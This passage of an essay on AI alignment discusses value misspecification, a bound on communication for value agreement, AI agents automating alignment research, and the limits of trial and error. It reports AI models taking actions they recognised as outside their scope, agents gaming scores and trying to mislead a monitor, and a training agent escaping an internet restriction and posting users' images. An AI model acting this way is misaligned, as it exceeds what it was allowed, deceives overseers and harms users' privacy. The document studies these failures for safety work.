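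Sometimes GPT-6 Astra's reasoning identified an action as outside its scope, but the model took the action anyway and justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Stating the limit more clearly might have removed some of these justifications, but in some tests the model attacked even after being instructed that anything not listed was out of bounds.

### The complexity of a wish

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether the hard part is getting a machine to understand what people want. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine that brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user wishes for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body into the distance. Adding "alive" to the wish would still allow terrible injuries, and ruling those out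 would still allow other disasters. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the user cares about.

Like the program that tells a riverbank from a money bank, a full statement of what we value may have too many parts for anyone to write by hand. Omissions are dangerous because the machine searches all possible outcomes for one that fits the wish, whether or not that outcome is ordinary.

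In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened this case. If someone describes the explosion to GPT-4 and asks whether it is a good way to rescue the mother, GPT-4 can correctly answer that it isn't. Its judgements are about as sensible as an ordinary person's over a wide range of situations. So people now have something close to the function that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected to be hard to specify, even though nobody wrote it out. Barnett claimed only that this part of the problem had turned out easier than they had suggested, not that alignment was solved.

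Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted a capable AI would understand what people want, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on that understanding. Rob Bensinger had made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Yudkowsky has since added a note to his own essay saying that it is about the complexity of what we want and was never a prediction that machines would fail to understand it.

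The reply is right that a model can know what people want and still not do it. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the simulations is a small example. Another is the models that praised dictators after training on insecure code, since they had presumably not forgotten what people consider harmful. But most of the time, today's models do roughly what their users mean.

The reply also partly misses Barnett's point, which was about what people can now specify. If a model can judge outcomes sensibly, engineers can use it to train or supervise another system, whatever the model itself would choose to do. But Barnett compares GPT-4 with an ordinary person on ordinary cases, and Gao and colleagues' curve gives a reason to expect GPT-4's judgement to be worse on cases that a search has selected because the model approves of them. Language models have made it much easier to get a good first test, but that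 doesn't mean the test is safe to optimise without limit.

### The cost of agreeing

Even a willing AI system would have to find out what people want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated the minimum communication this would take. He considers N agents, some people and some AI systems, and M objectives. Each agent estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well things are going on each objective. The agents exchange messages until their estimates are very likely to be within a small distance ε of each other on every objective.

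Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, they must exchange at least about

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, up to a constant factor. This holds even if all of them are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With one person, one AI system and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27 bits for each objective, so a thousand objectives would need only a few kilobytes. With a million people, it gives nearly 7 × 10^12 bits for each objective, or about 800 gigabytes.

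The bound is therefore mild for one person with a modest number of objectives. It becomes prohibitive if a huge population must agree, or if there are as many objectives as there are possible situations. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a smaller set of priorities.

That conclusion assumes the worst case is typical. In the worst case, agreement on one objective doesn't help with the others, but real preferences overlap a great deal. Somebody who learns that a friend hates being lied to can guess the friend's view of many other things. A language model also starts with far more knowledge of what people tend to want than someone who had never met a human would have. However, the bound covers only the exchange of information. A system could exchange all the necessary bits, agree exactly with everyone about what they want, and still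 do something else.

Checking a sample of situations can miss rare but serious failures, so Nayebi recommends concentrating checks on situations where a mistake would be dangerous. That seems sensible whether or not his worst case is realistic, but it requires people to know roughly where the dangers are.

### Ten failures that a machine could measure

Engineers can make progress without a complete test. If they can measure one particular failure, they can try remedies and keep what works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten failures, including deception, flattery, harmful power seeking and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Three to five existing benchmarks, or sets of test questions, defined the score for each failure.

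Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short description of a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small language model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model. Each agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

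For each benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark to get a result above zero. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

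The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, their top method also helped on a benchmark that the search hadn't used, and the chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most also did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because a search on only one didn't produce a result that carried over.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison therefore shows the value of repeated attempts more than the quality of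 either side's ideas.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the model's score on simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The search had optimised for this same kind of test, so the 65% probably overstates the improvement.

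The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Some copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive later training on other tasks. This could matter, since GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent but worse at staying within its scope.

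### Errors that trial and error misses

All ten failures already had benchmarks, and the researchers limit their claim to such cases. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) discuss research that has no benchmark, such as deciding whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough. They argue that, even without any sabotage, AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then wrongly believe that they had succeeded, whereas they would know that they had failed if the search found nothing.

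The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made a more general argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He thinks people will probably fix a problem as long as they can see it and try again. So if AI causes a catastrophe, it will probably be because something broke this cycle. AI might improve too fast for anyone to respond, or a system might behave well until it no longer had to. People might also never think to ask about the problem. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works perfectly. The design is also easy to turn into a bomb, but nobody asked about that, and no test of the generator would reveal it.

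Wentworth is especially critical of training on human approval, because it rewards hiding a problem as much as solving it. The robot hand in front of the camera shows how this can happen. Faults that people don't notice remain, as do exploits that a monitor misses. Asking people more questions of the same kind won't remove these faults if they can't see what is wrong.

He doesn't show how likely these situations are. He also gives too little credit to work that makes more failures visible. Chen and colleagues' unused benchmarks and simulated conversations could catch a method that only improved the original scores. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is an ordinary success for trial and error, because tests exposed the problem before release and the company can try again. Proving safety in advance, as in guaranteed safe AI, would make trials less important, but it would need an exact specification,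 which these behaviours lack.

Noticing an error in time doesn't mean it can be undone. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Engadget reports that OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing websites. OpenAI can change the agents' training, but it can't ensure that nobody has kept a copy of the images.

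For failures that don't yet have a benchmark, Chen and colleagues suggest building one automatically from a few examples of the new behaviour. That would let people tackle more failures by trial and error, but somebody would still have to notice the first examples, and the damage from those examples would have to be recoverable.
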